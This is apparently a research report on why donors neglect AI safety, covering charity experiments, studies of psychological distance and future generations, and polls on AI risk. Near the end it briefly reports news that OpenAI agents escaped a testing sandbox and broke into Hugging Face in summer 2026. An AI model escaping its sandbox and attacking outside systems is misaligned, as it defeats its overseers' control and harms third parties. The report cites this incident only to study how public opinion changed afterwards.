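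When people had to choose one charity, 82% chose their favourite and 18% chose the deworming charity. Another group could also split the gift equally, which Caviola and Greene call bundling. In that group, 52% split the gift, 46% gave everything to their favourite and 3% gave everything to the deworming charity. The average amount for deworming was 76% higher when people could split the gift ($14.51, compared with $8.23). Total gifts did not differ significantly, so the extra money came mainly from the favourite charities.

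Splitting appears to work because the first dollars to a favourite charity matter most to the donor. In another experiment, 31% of people accepted a split that gave their favourite only 10% of the money, and 46% did when it got 40%. Raising its share from 60% to 90% increased acceptance only from 59% to 64%. Donors seem to get the warm glow of supporting a favourite from about half of the gift, which leaves the other half for something else.

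In a follow-up, Caviola and Greene varied whether the effective charity worked on global poverty, animal welfare or global catastrophic risk. The option to split a donation increased giving to that charity by a similar amount in each case. This was the only one of these experiments to offer anything like an AI safety charity. It compared the increases from splitting rather than the total each charity received, so it does not show that catastrophic risk was as popular as poverty. The researchers had also told people that the charity was highly effective, which a sceptical donor would doubt.

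Caviola and Greene then added matching funds, with a higher rate for donors who gave more to the effective charity. The rate was 5% for giving everything to the favourite charity, 25% for an equal split and 50% for giving everything to the effective one. Among 421 people, this raised the average donation to the effective charity from $17.77 to $27.47. The matching cost $3.73 per person, so each matching dollar produced about $2.60 extra for the effective charity.

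In micromatching, ordinary donors supply the matching money by putting their own gift to the effective charity into a fund that matches later donors' gifts. In a test with 145 people, 34% agreed to do this, and they gave about four times as much as the matching required.

In November 2020 Caviola and Greene launched Giving Multiplier, a website that uses both methods. By the end of 2021 it had raised over $1.5 million from 3,450 donations. The median gift was $100, and 73% of donors said they had not heard of the effective charity they chose. Donors were not randomly assigned, so the results show that the method can raise money but not how much it increases giving. *Giving Multiplier after 14 months* also reports that posts on Reddit and Twitter got thousands of likes but very few donations, while several podcasts brought in many donors.

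Giving Multiplier's own totals show that donors had given $6.07 million by June 2026, with $3.87 million (64%) going to the recommended charities. That is about 1% of what the major funders gave to AI safety in 2025 alone, and most of it may have gone to other causes. Users choose from a menu that covers several causes, but neither the published analysis nor the public totals break the money down by cause, so they do not show how many users chose a long-term cause.

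### Dislike of uncertainty or reasonable doubt

Donors may avoid speculative causes because they dislike uncertainty itself, or because they do not believe figures that nobody can check. Either way, they would give to mosquito nets rather than AI safety.

Exley's students did not seem to dislike uncertainty in itself. When both options gave money to the Red Cross, they valued a 50% chance of a donation at about half as much as a certain one. At the lowest chances, they valued the possible donation at more than its average payout. But they knew the exact odds, and the lowest chance was 5%, far higher than the chance that a small gift prevents a catastrophe.

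Participants in the study by Caviola and colleagues had to rely on what the experts told them. In the repeat study, participants' trust in the experts was lowest in the choice involving risk, at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for disaster relief. Trust was also most closely related to their choices there (r = 0.60). We would expect this if doubt were the obstacle, though people may also say they distrust experts whose advice they dislike. Some dislike of uncertainty probably remains, because people who read the explanation were more willing to say that the riskier charity saved more lives (5.0) than to give to it (4.3).

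Supporters of AI safety work can have the same doubt. A commenter on the forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* called the work critical but doubted the very high estimates of its value, because global health charities get much clearer feedback on their estimates and still find estimating hard.

Holden Karnofsky made the general argument in 2011, while he was at GiveWell. A sensible donor starts with an idea of what a typical charity achieves and adjusts it towards a charity's own claim, but adjusts less when the claim is less reliable. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve, the donor's estimate is

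estimate = typical value + w × (claim − typical value), with w = s² / (s² + e²),

where s is how widely the donor thinks charities differ and e is how far off the claim could be.

Suppose a typical charity does 1 unit of good per dollar. A mosquito net charity claims 10 units, with a likely error of 2, and an AI safety charity claims 1,000, with a likely error of 500. A donor who thinks charities differ by about 5 units will rate the nets at 8.8 and AI safety at 1.1. The donor can then reasonably ignore most of the AI safety claim, and doubling both that claim and its likely error would barely change the rating.

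The result depends heavily on s. A donor who thinks charities differ by about 100 units will rate the nets at 10 and AI safety at 39. Caviola and colleagues report that experts think the best global poverty charities are about 100 times as effective as the average one, while most people think the difference is much smaller. Donors may therefore be right to discount claims they cannot check, but discount them too much.

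An experiment could separate donors' doubt about an estimate from their dislike of uncertain results. All participants would read the same estimate of the chance that an AI safety project succeeds, and half would also see how accurate the forecasters had been on earlier questions. The project's success would be equally uncertain for both groups, so if the second group gave more, doubt about the estimate must have been holding some donors back.

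## Experiments on distance in time and concern for future people

Long-term AI risk can feel remote as well as uncertain. A mosquito net protects a child this year, while the worst harm from AI may come decades from now, to people not yet born. Psychologists have studied whether this remoteness changes how people think about a problem, how much they feel for its victims and how much they give.

### Four kinds of distance

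Most of this research starts from construal-level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to develop in the 1990s. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant, whether in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. For example, people may think of moving house as a fresh start when the move is a year away, but as packing boxes when it is tomorrow.

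AI risk is near in some of these ways and far in others. It is near in space, because a global catastrophe would reach every town. In time, opinions vary enormously. Some specialists expect dangerous AI within a few years, but Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite two surveys from the 2000s in which a slight majority did not expect humanity ever to go extinct. Most of the others thought extinction was at least 500 years away. (Those surveys asked about extinction from any cause, long before most people had used an AI model.)

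Donors' social distance from the victims of an AI catastrophe depends on its date, since the victims would include their own families if it came soon but only strangers if it came in two centuries. Whatever the date, the catastrophe also seems distant because many people who worry about it still think it improbable.

The theory is that people think more about the purposes of distant things and less about practical details, not that they care less about them. This could even favour AI safety, since the purpose of protecting humanity is more attractive than the detail of paying a researcher's salary. Campaigners who try to make a danger feel closer are making the further assumption that closeness makes people act.

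### Testing the theory

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested the theory's central claim in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Participants read about everyday actions and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The researchers varied one kind of distance at a time, such as whether participants imagined doing these things tomorrow or next year.

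| Distance | Close version and distant version | Original effect (d) | New effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow, or next year | 0.92 (32 people) | 0.08 |
| Space | A flat nearby, or one in a far-off city | 0.55 (68 people) | 0.04 |
| Social | Somebody similar, or somebody very different | no original study | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A 95% chance of an event, or a 5% chance | no original study | 0.03 |

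The social result was the opposite of what was predicted, apparently because the abstract descriptions also sounded more positive. When the researchers adjusted for this, the effect was almost exactly zero. The original experiments were as small as the first studies of identified victims, so their estimates could have been too large in the same way.

Supporters of the theory dispute this verdict. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply, argues that many participants were inattentive, that some were not tested in their native language, and that the scenarios were confusing or weak. It also reports a new study that did find an effect of time. Such problems might explain a smaller effect, but they would have to be very serious to reduce it from 0.92 to 0.08.

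The dispute is about abstract thinking, and participants in these laboratory experiments gave no money. Distance in time could still affect giving for another reason, such as how much good people expect a gift to do.

### Distance, expected impact and empathy

*Too Far to Help* (Toure-Tillery and Fishbach, 2017) found that people expect a gift to have more impact on recipients who live nearby. The researchers think people borrow this idea from the physical world, where a shout sounds louder to somebody close. In their studies, university alumni gave more when they lived closer to the university, and also when the researchers made the same distance seem shorter. Expected impact helped explain the link between distance and giving.

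Alumni who live near their old university may also visit it more, so the studies that varied only how far away it seemed are better evidence. All of this evidence concerns physical distance, and few people would call the threat from AI far away in that sense. But for most people in the world, a gift to a research group in California would go somewhere far away.

*Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, by Coleman and DeSteno, reports four experiments on distance in time with 4,698 people. In the first, 399 people read about Mary, who trips while jogging and breaks her ankle. Half read that this happened in 2022 and half that it happened in 2047. People felt less distress about the 2047 accident (d = 0.23). A second experiment with 672 people, in which Mary had trouble breathing, gave a similar result (d = 0.28).

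Coleman and DeSteno conclude that people expect future victims to suffer as much as present ones but feel less for them. The claim about expected suffering is less certain than the claim about feeling. In both experiments, participants rated Mary's pain slightly lower when it was in the future (d = 0.15 and d = 0.14). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the two combined would be. A further study that asked only about pain found no difference.

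In the second experiment, people who had read about the future Mary agreed more strongly that the lives of people born in 25 to 100 years should count equally with lives today. They averaged 4.3 on a seven-point scale, against 3.8 for people who had read about the present-day Mary. So thinking about a future victim strengthened people's support for this principle even though it weakened their feelings. Both groups then considered treating 3 people with a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years. On average they leaned towards the 3, though those who had read about the future Mary leaned less strongly. This may not show indifference to the future, because people who expect a cure by then have a good reason to help the 3.

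A third experiment compared two charities of the same type and found smaller gifts to the one that helped people in the future. In the fourth, asking people to vividly imagine the future suffering reduced the gap in empathy. That may not increase giving, because Moche and colleagues' imagery task made people feel more for a child without changing what they offered.

### How bad people think extinction would be

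Longtermists care about extinction mostly because of the people who would never live. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to test whether someone shares this view. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the opposite, because only the second war would end human history.

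Schubert and colleagues turned this into an experiment that compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. In the British sample, 257 people read this basic version, and 213 of them ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked those 213 which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying.

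If 8 billion people are alive, a catastrophe that kills 80% of them causes 6.4 billion deaths, and one that kills everyone causes 1.6 billion more. People who count only these deaths should find the step from no catastrophe to 80% worse than the step from 80% to 100%, but those who also count all the generations that would have followed should find the second step worse. Only 23% of participants judged the second step worse, which the researchers call judging extinction "uniquely bad".

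Other participants read different versions. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anybody survived. The last described that future as free of war, crime and depression, and said that survivors of the 80% catastrophe would eventually reach it too. These are the shares who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

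| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one had 855. Every difference from the basic version was statistically significant except the one for the sterility version in the American sample. The results suggest that people think first about the victims and rarely consider the distant future unless somebody mentions it. Because the reminder pointed to what to consider, some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Still, people responded to how good the future would be, as they would if they were weighing what extinction would destroy.

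Among Oxford students, 37% judged extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% when the future was very good. Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups about existential risk, all of whom named reducing that risk as their most important cause. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking (86%) judged extinction uniquely bad, and 95% did when the future was very good. The group was small, and the researchers chose its members for their priorities rather than their jobs. Many had probably met Parfit's argument before, so the result doesn't show whether this belief led them to the cause or they acquired it through their involvement.

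Schubert and colleagues think that people's failure to see extinction as uniquely bad may partly explain why society spends so little on preventing it. But people can want to prevent extinction without valuing future generations. In the first study, 183 Americans gave an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 for how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented. They also rated the importance of funding this work compared with other areas of government, such as education and health care. Their average was 5.4 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint and 7 meant that preventing extinction was much more important.

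Taken literally, these people's answers put extinction ahead of schools and hospitals, but the survey was about extinction and the question involved no sums of money. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) found more moderate views in five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought preventing extinction deserved much more money, but saw it as one of several important issues. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and people thought the chance would have to be about 30% for prevention to become the highest priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change their priorities.

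A 5% chance of 8 billion deaths equals 400 million expected deaths, excluding future people. Participants in these studies apparently don't multiply this way, which is another form of the scope neglect seen in the bird survey.

### Texts and letters about future generations

Most people agree that they owe something to future generations. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility to future generations*, analysed surveys of 109,513 people in 34 European countries from 2009 to 2011. In 33 of the countries, a majority supported reforms to benefit future generations, even if this meant some sacrifice now. In American samples, political conservatives felt less of this responsibility than liberals did, but its link with ideology was about half as strong as the link between ideology and feeling responsible for reducing climate change.

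In their main experiment, Syropoulos and colleagues tried to get people to act on this agreement. They randomly divided 3,175 Americans into six groups. One group read 385 words from *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill. Another wrote a letter to somebody born that year, who would be 28 in 2050, about what the writer could do to give them a sustainable future. A third group wrote about the legacy they hoped to leave, a fourth wrote about sacrifices that earlier generations had made, and a fifth watched a one-minute video about preserving the Grand Canyon. The control group described their daily routine.

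All participants then answered questions about responsibility and climate policy. They also decided how much of a $10 prize, if they won it, they would give to Trees for the Future, a tree-planting charity. The table shows the control group's averages and how much each of the other groups differed from them.

| Task | Responsibility to future generations (1 to 7) | Support for environmental policy (1 to 6) | Gift from $10 |
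|---|---|---|---|
| Control group's average | 5.17 | 4.49 | $3.31 |
| Longtermist text | +0.18 | +0.15 | +$0.14 |
| Letter to a future person | +0.37 | +0.19 | +$0.49 |
| Legacy | +0.27 | +0.11 | +$0.26 |
| Past sacrifices | +0.29 | +0.03 | +$0.16 |
| Video | +0.19 | +0.10 | +$0.23 |

All five tasks significantly raised felt responsibility. Only the letter and the longtermist text significantly raised policy support, and only the letter significantly raised donations. The longtermist text raised policy support without mentioning climate change, which shows that a general argument can raise support on a particular issue. Its effect on donations could plausibly be anything from a 22-cent fall to a 51-cent rise.

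The letter increased gifts by 15%, but there are several reasons for caution. The researchers compared five tasks with the control group, and the letter's result (p = 0.012) would narrowly miss the stricter threshold usually applied to five comparisons. The letter group was the smallest, with 478 people against 514 to 555 in the others, so some people who disliked writing may have dropped out, leaving a more willing group. The 35-cent gap between the letter and the longtermist text could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not prove that writing a letter works better than reading philosophy.

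The gifts were also very cheap. Only one participant would win the $10, so someone who promised $3.31 of it gave up about a tenth of a cent on average.

People who already hold longtermist beliefs do seem to give more. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) summarises studies that used a questionnaire to identify people with unusually strong concern for both near and distant generations. These people made larger gifts to charities that benefit future generations and put more effort into tasks that help those generations. They were also more altruistic towards strangers alive today, so longtermism may be a sign of generosity rather than its cause.

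### Letters that an AI model wrote

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents with a child aged 15 or under two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. One group read a factual report, and a second read letters from a fictional person living in 2050. Parents in the third group gave their child's name, age and location, and the AI model GPT-4 wrote letters as if from that child as an adult.

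The main analysis covers the 1,654 parents who read about both futures. The letters increased empathy for people living in 2050 by about 0.6 points but had no detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity. A letter from the parent's own child did no better than one from a stranger.

The letters may have had a modest effect on donations that the study didn't detect. For each extra point of empathy, the share of parents who donated was five percentage points higher, so if empathy causes giving, the letters should have raised that share by about three percentage points. The measured increase was three percentage points for the stranger's letter and four for the child's, but the study was too small to distinguish such changes from zero.

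The policy result is more informative. By the same reasoning, the extra empathy should have raised policy support by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but the results make a rise of even 0.2 unlikely. Either empathy doesn't cause support, or the letters had another effect that offset the gain from empathy. The letters may have made the good future seem less likely, since parents who read them rated its likelihood 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than parents who read the report. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is only suggestive.

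The groups in the analysis may also have differed to begin with. They include 659 parents who read the report but only 515 and 480 who read the letters, which suggests that more people gave up on the letters. If the parents who kept reading were more interested, the letters would tend to look more effective than they were, but policy support did not rise.

### The test in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of such methods, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. It tested 11 ways, nominated by researchers, to encourage action on climate change, including writing a letter to a member of a future generation and an exercise to make climate change feel psychologically closer. The study randomly assigned each person to one of these or to a control group that read a passage of literature.

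It then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a task that funded trees. In the task, participants could search through pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight.

The exercise on distance raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The letter raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. A task designed to provoke negative emotions increased willingness to share information by 12 percentage points. No method led people to plant more trees than the control group did, and four appeared to reduce planting, including the letter and the exercise on distance.

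Those four also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some negative effects remained, and five other methods appeared to increase planting. This adjustment is less reliable than the random comparison because people who spend longer on a task may differ from those who hurry.

The letter therefore raised gifts in Syropoulos and colleagues' experiment but reduced effort in the larger one. Both results may be right, because giving away part of a possible prize takes no time, whereas searching through numbers is tedious, especially for somebody who has just written a letter. But the larger study had more than 18 times as many participants, and it does not support the idea that concern for future people leads to costly action. For gifts, Syropoulos and colleagues' 49 cents is still the main positive result, and Powdthavee and colleagues'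 estimates are too imprecise to confirm or refute it.

If letters do work, it may not be because they make the future feel closer. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods among 7,624 American adults, one of which was writing a letter to a child the writer knew well. The letter increased people's intentions to act and to share petitions, but it did not make climate change feel any nearer to them in time, place or social closeness. It did make them feel angrier, more hopeful, more determined and more confident that they could act. The study measured intentions to donate, not donations.

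### From climate and trees to AI

None of these outcomes involved AI safety. The pattern most likely to carry over is that thinking about future people reliably makes readers feel more responsible, sometimes makes them favour a policy, and may make them slightly more generous. If an AI charity could raise the public's gifts by 15%, as the letter did, those gifts would go from roughly $7 million a year to $8 million.

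The effects could be larger or smaller for AI than for climate change. Average belief in climate change was already 86 out of 100 in the 63-country study, so messages had little room to raise it. Views of AI are newer and may be easier to change. But a gift to a tree-planting charity produces a tree, whose purpose anybody can understand. The result of a gift to AI safety is less definite, so readers who feel the same new sense of responsibility may not see how giving would fulfill it.

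Longtermist appeals could persuade people that future generations matter without raising more money. Schubert and colleagues showed that a short reminder can get many more people to take the loss of future generations into account, but they did not ask anyone for money. When Syropoulos and colleagues asked for donations, MacAskill's text added only 14 cents, which could have been chance.

Most of these findings matter less if people expect the danger within years, and polls can measure whether they do. The 6.4 billion deaths that most of Schubert and colleagues' participants found so terrible would then be a present concern, and discounting for delay would hardly reduce the stakes.

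A closer date would make the risk much less distant in time and socially, but no more likely. It might not increase giving much, since Powdthavee and colleagues found that a letter from a parent's own child had no advantage. But both letters they compared were about 2050, and nobody in the study had reason to fear for the next few years, so the result is weak evidence about readers who do.

A near danger can also make a gift seem less useful. Some AI safety work, such as training new researchers, takes years to produce results. A donor who expects a catastrophe in three years may agree with campaigners about the danger but doubt that a fellowship starting next summer will help in time.

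## What polls show about concern, priority and willingness to pay

### Concern when a pollster raises the subject

Most AI polls name a danger and ask how much it worries people, which is a lower bar than asking whether they consider it a priority or would pay to address it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of American adults said they were concerned about human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

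Pew asks a milder question, about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. In Pew's yearly results, the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

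On other questions, Americans' views of AI are still becoming more negative. In March 2026, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). A survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's figures are probably lower because respondents could also answer that AI does equal amounts of good and harm.

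Lack of familiarity with AI does not explain these views. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half used AI chatbots, yet more people expected AI to have a bad effect on them than a good one.

### What people name without a prompt

In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, to see whether people would name AI unprompted. Elsey and Moss work at Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies how to do the most good. They ran the survey from 31 July to 2 August 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and weighted the answers to match the British population.

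About 9% named AI. In an earlier YouGov poll, in 2023, people in Britain could pick up to three possible causes from a list, and about 17% picked AI.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list (2024) | Picked from YouGov's list (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
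| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey named three causes, while people in YouGov's poll picked about two on average. That should make YouGov's percentages lower, and for most causes they are. Nuclear war is an exception partly because many people in the Rethink Priorities survey wrote only "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. AI, the other exception, scored almost twice as high in YouGov's poll, where people chose from a list.

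Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons. People may not think of AI on their own but find the danger plausible when they see it, or they may think of it but worry that writing it down will look silly. Either would hurt fundraising, because someone who never thinks of AI will not look for an AI safety charity, and someone who finds the subject embarrassing is unlikely to ask friends to give. Earlier surveys with the same kind of open question found similar shares, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people, but the share may have grown in the more than two years since the study.

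Answers are even less stable when surveys ask for a probability. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found a median of 5% for extinction this century from any cause, which must be at least as likely as extinction from AI alone. The two surveys had different participants and wording, but the gap suggests that many people have no settled estimate and work one out when asked.

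### AI among other problems

People are much more likely to be concerned about AI than to rank it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted for the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

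Gallup's question makes AI even less likely to come up, because people have to name the country's most important problem themselves. Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 adults from 1 to 19 July. Twenty-eight per cent named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 11% the cost of living. Under 0.5%, or fewer than six people, named computers or technology.

| What the pollster measured | Poll | Share |
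|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | 73% |
| Belief that extinction through AI is likely | Jain, US, May to June 2026 | 27% |
| AI as one of three likely causes of extinction, unprompted | Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | 9% |
| AI as one of the two most important issues | Jain, US, May to June 2026 | 6% |
| Technology as the country's most important problem, unprompted | Gallup, US, July 2026 | under 0.5% |

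The pattern extends beyond the United States. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average.

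Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60%, citing Seismic's survey and a 2023 British government survey. A post on an online forum instead says Seismic found a fall from 67% to 36%. Seismic did its fieldwork in a single month, so its survey alone cannot show a fall, and the post must be comparing it with another poll or comparing two questions. The 60% figure is more reliable because it comes from the people who ran the survey. However, concern may not have been steady, since one of the surveys covered only Britain and the other covered five countries.

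A cause can raise a lot of money without ranking high in polls about national problems, though a low rank can explain why politicians feel little pressure to act on AI. In Gallup's July poll, only 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change as the country's top problem, but climate philanthropy is still many times larger than AI safety philanthropy. Cancer and other diseases were under 0.5%, level with technology, and Americans give billions of dollars to medical charities. Gallup asks about "this country", which makes people think of politics. A person can regard inflation as the nation's biggest problem and still give to cancer research because a parent died of cancer.

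Internet searches are closer to behaviour than poll answers. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after well-known scientists and executives signed a public warning in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

### Support for rules

People agree far more about regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. When Quinnipiac offered four statements about what AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.

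The AP-NORC poll interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Eight in ten called human control of AI an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. The list of priorities also included protecting workers and promoting innovation, and respondents could rate every item very important.

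Many Americans also think their government is doing too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 74% held this view, up from 69% in April 2025. In a 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, the figure was 65%. One of the centre's analysts, quoted in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, said the survey found majorities with this view across the political spectrum.

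Support is weaker for some specific measures. Jain reports that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries where AI has already spread furthest.

Quinnipiac tried to test whether people would support regulation despite a drawback by asking whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Most of the 86% who said yes wanted AI to slow down anyway, so their answers don't show that they would accept a drawback in exchange for safety.

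### What would people pay?

These figures don't measure how much people would pay. Participants in a study by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues thought that preventing extinction deserved much more funding, but this doesn't show how much tax they would accept, or whether they would rather cut spending on schools or roads. Most respondents could also support a safety standard without paying for it, because AI companies would bear the cost.

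Climate polls show that fewer people are willing to pay as the price rises. In a 2018 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, 57% of Americans said they would pay a monthly charge of $1 on their electricity bill to combat climate change, and 23% said they would pay $40.

If 57% of American adults paid $1 a month for AI safety, they would raise about $1.8 billion a year, roughly what Manifund expects all the main funders together to give in 2026. But the 57% comes from a climate poll, and there is no reason to assume people would answer the same way about AI. Respondents were also considering a charge on everyone's bills, which, like the $30 tax in the earlier example, is easier to support than a gift.

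Answers to hypothetical questions about payment are also unreliable, and the bird survey suggests they may barely reflect the size of the benefit. A useful poll on AI would therefore randomly vary the price and the size of the risk reduction people are offered, and would ask some about a tax and others about a donation. If free riding is the obstacle, support for the tax should be much higher than willingness to donate. If people doubt the danger or the remedy, both should be low.

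### Do people believe the danger is real?

People may not donate because they doubt that an AI catastrophe will happen. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from several studies that the public, like experts, considers AI catastrophes unlikely. Only 27% of respondents in Jain's poll called extinction likely, so many of the 73% who are concerned must be worried about something they think probably won't happen. Such concern is sensible, just as people sensibly insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

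However, voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction hardly rank it higher as an issue than other voters do. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, or one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about one in 18 put AI in their top two. Both ratios are rough because of rounding. If doubt about the danger were the main reason for neglecting AI, the difference should be much larger.

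Perhaps some of these voters don't believe it. Choosing "likely" is an easy way to express dislike of AI companies, and pollsters cannot tell an angry answer from a considered forecast. Jain and a colleague offer another explanation, that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. This resembles psychological distance, but experiments on distance give little reason to expect that making a danger feel closer would lead people to donate.

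Quinnipiac's question about "future AI systems" gave no date, so someone who fears AI in 2030 and someone who fears AI in 2130 would both count among the 73%. The Rethink Priorities survey of Americans asked about risk by 2100, and its median answer of 15% would be about 2% per decade if spread evenly over the rest of the century. That is a large risk by public safety standards, but a person who holds this view can easily put off thinking about it. Recent experience may be leading people to expect the danger sooner. In March, a slight majority told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

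### Do people think anything can be done?

Helplessness is another possible explanation, and Americans have little faith in the institutions that would have to act. In a Fox News poll in January 2026, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports similar doubts from a May poll of 2,064 people. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job.

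Trust in companies is no higher. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% of respondents in the Bentley-Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

These answers measure trust in particular institutions, not whether people think anything will help. The 86% who want safety standards would have little reason to want them if they thought catastrophe was inevitable. Most people seem to think that rules would help but that nobody in charge will make good ones.

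Distrust of both politicians and companies should in principle benefit charities, since people might want to pay independent researchers or campaigners to watch both. But they would first need to know that such groups exist and trust them more than they trust everyone else. Surveys about parties and companies don't show whether they do. An AI safety charity could find out by asking people who are very worried about AI whether they can name an organisation that works on the problem and whether they think a gift to it would help.

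### Before and after the break-ins

Jain expects opinion to move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and compares AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would damage Republicans. The AI agent break-ins of summer 2026 are a first test of this. Fadilpašić's *This one was different from anything we had handled before* (2026) reported the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* describes how the OpenAI agents behind it had escaped from a test.

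Worry about the pace of AI probably did not fall between May and July. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast on 9 to 11 May, and 63% on 25 to 27 July, days after the news. But the May answers add up to 100% and the July answers to only 89%, probably because YouGov let people say "not sure" in July. Among those who gave an opinion in July, 71% said too fast, the same as in May.

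| Measure | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast, among people with an opinion (YouGov) | 71%, May | 71%, late July |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March | 53%, September |
| Technology is the most important problem (Gallup) | 1% in April, under 0.5% from May to July | 1%, probably August and September |

The last figure, from *Most Important Problem*, Gallup's record of its monthly results, is only a return to technology's April level. Gallup's usual sample is also too small to reliably pick up small changes in such rare answers. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people in each poll, roughly twice as many as Gallup interviewed in July.

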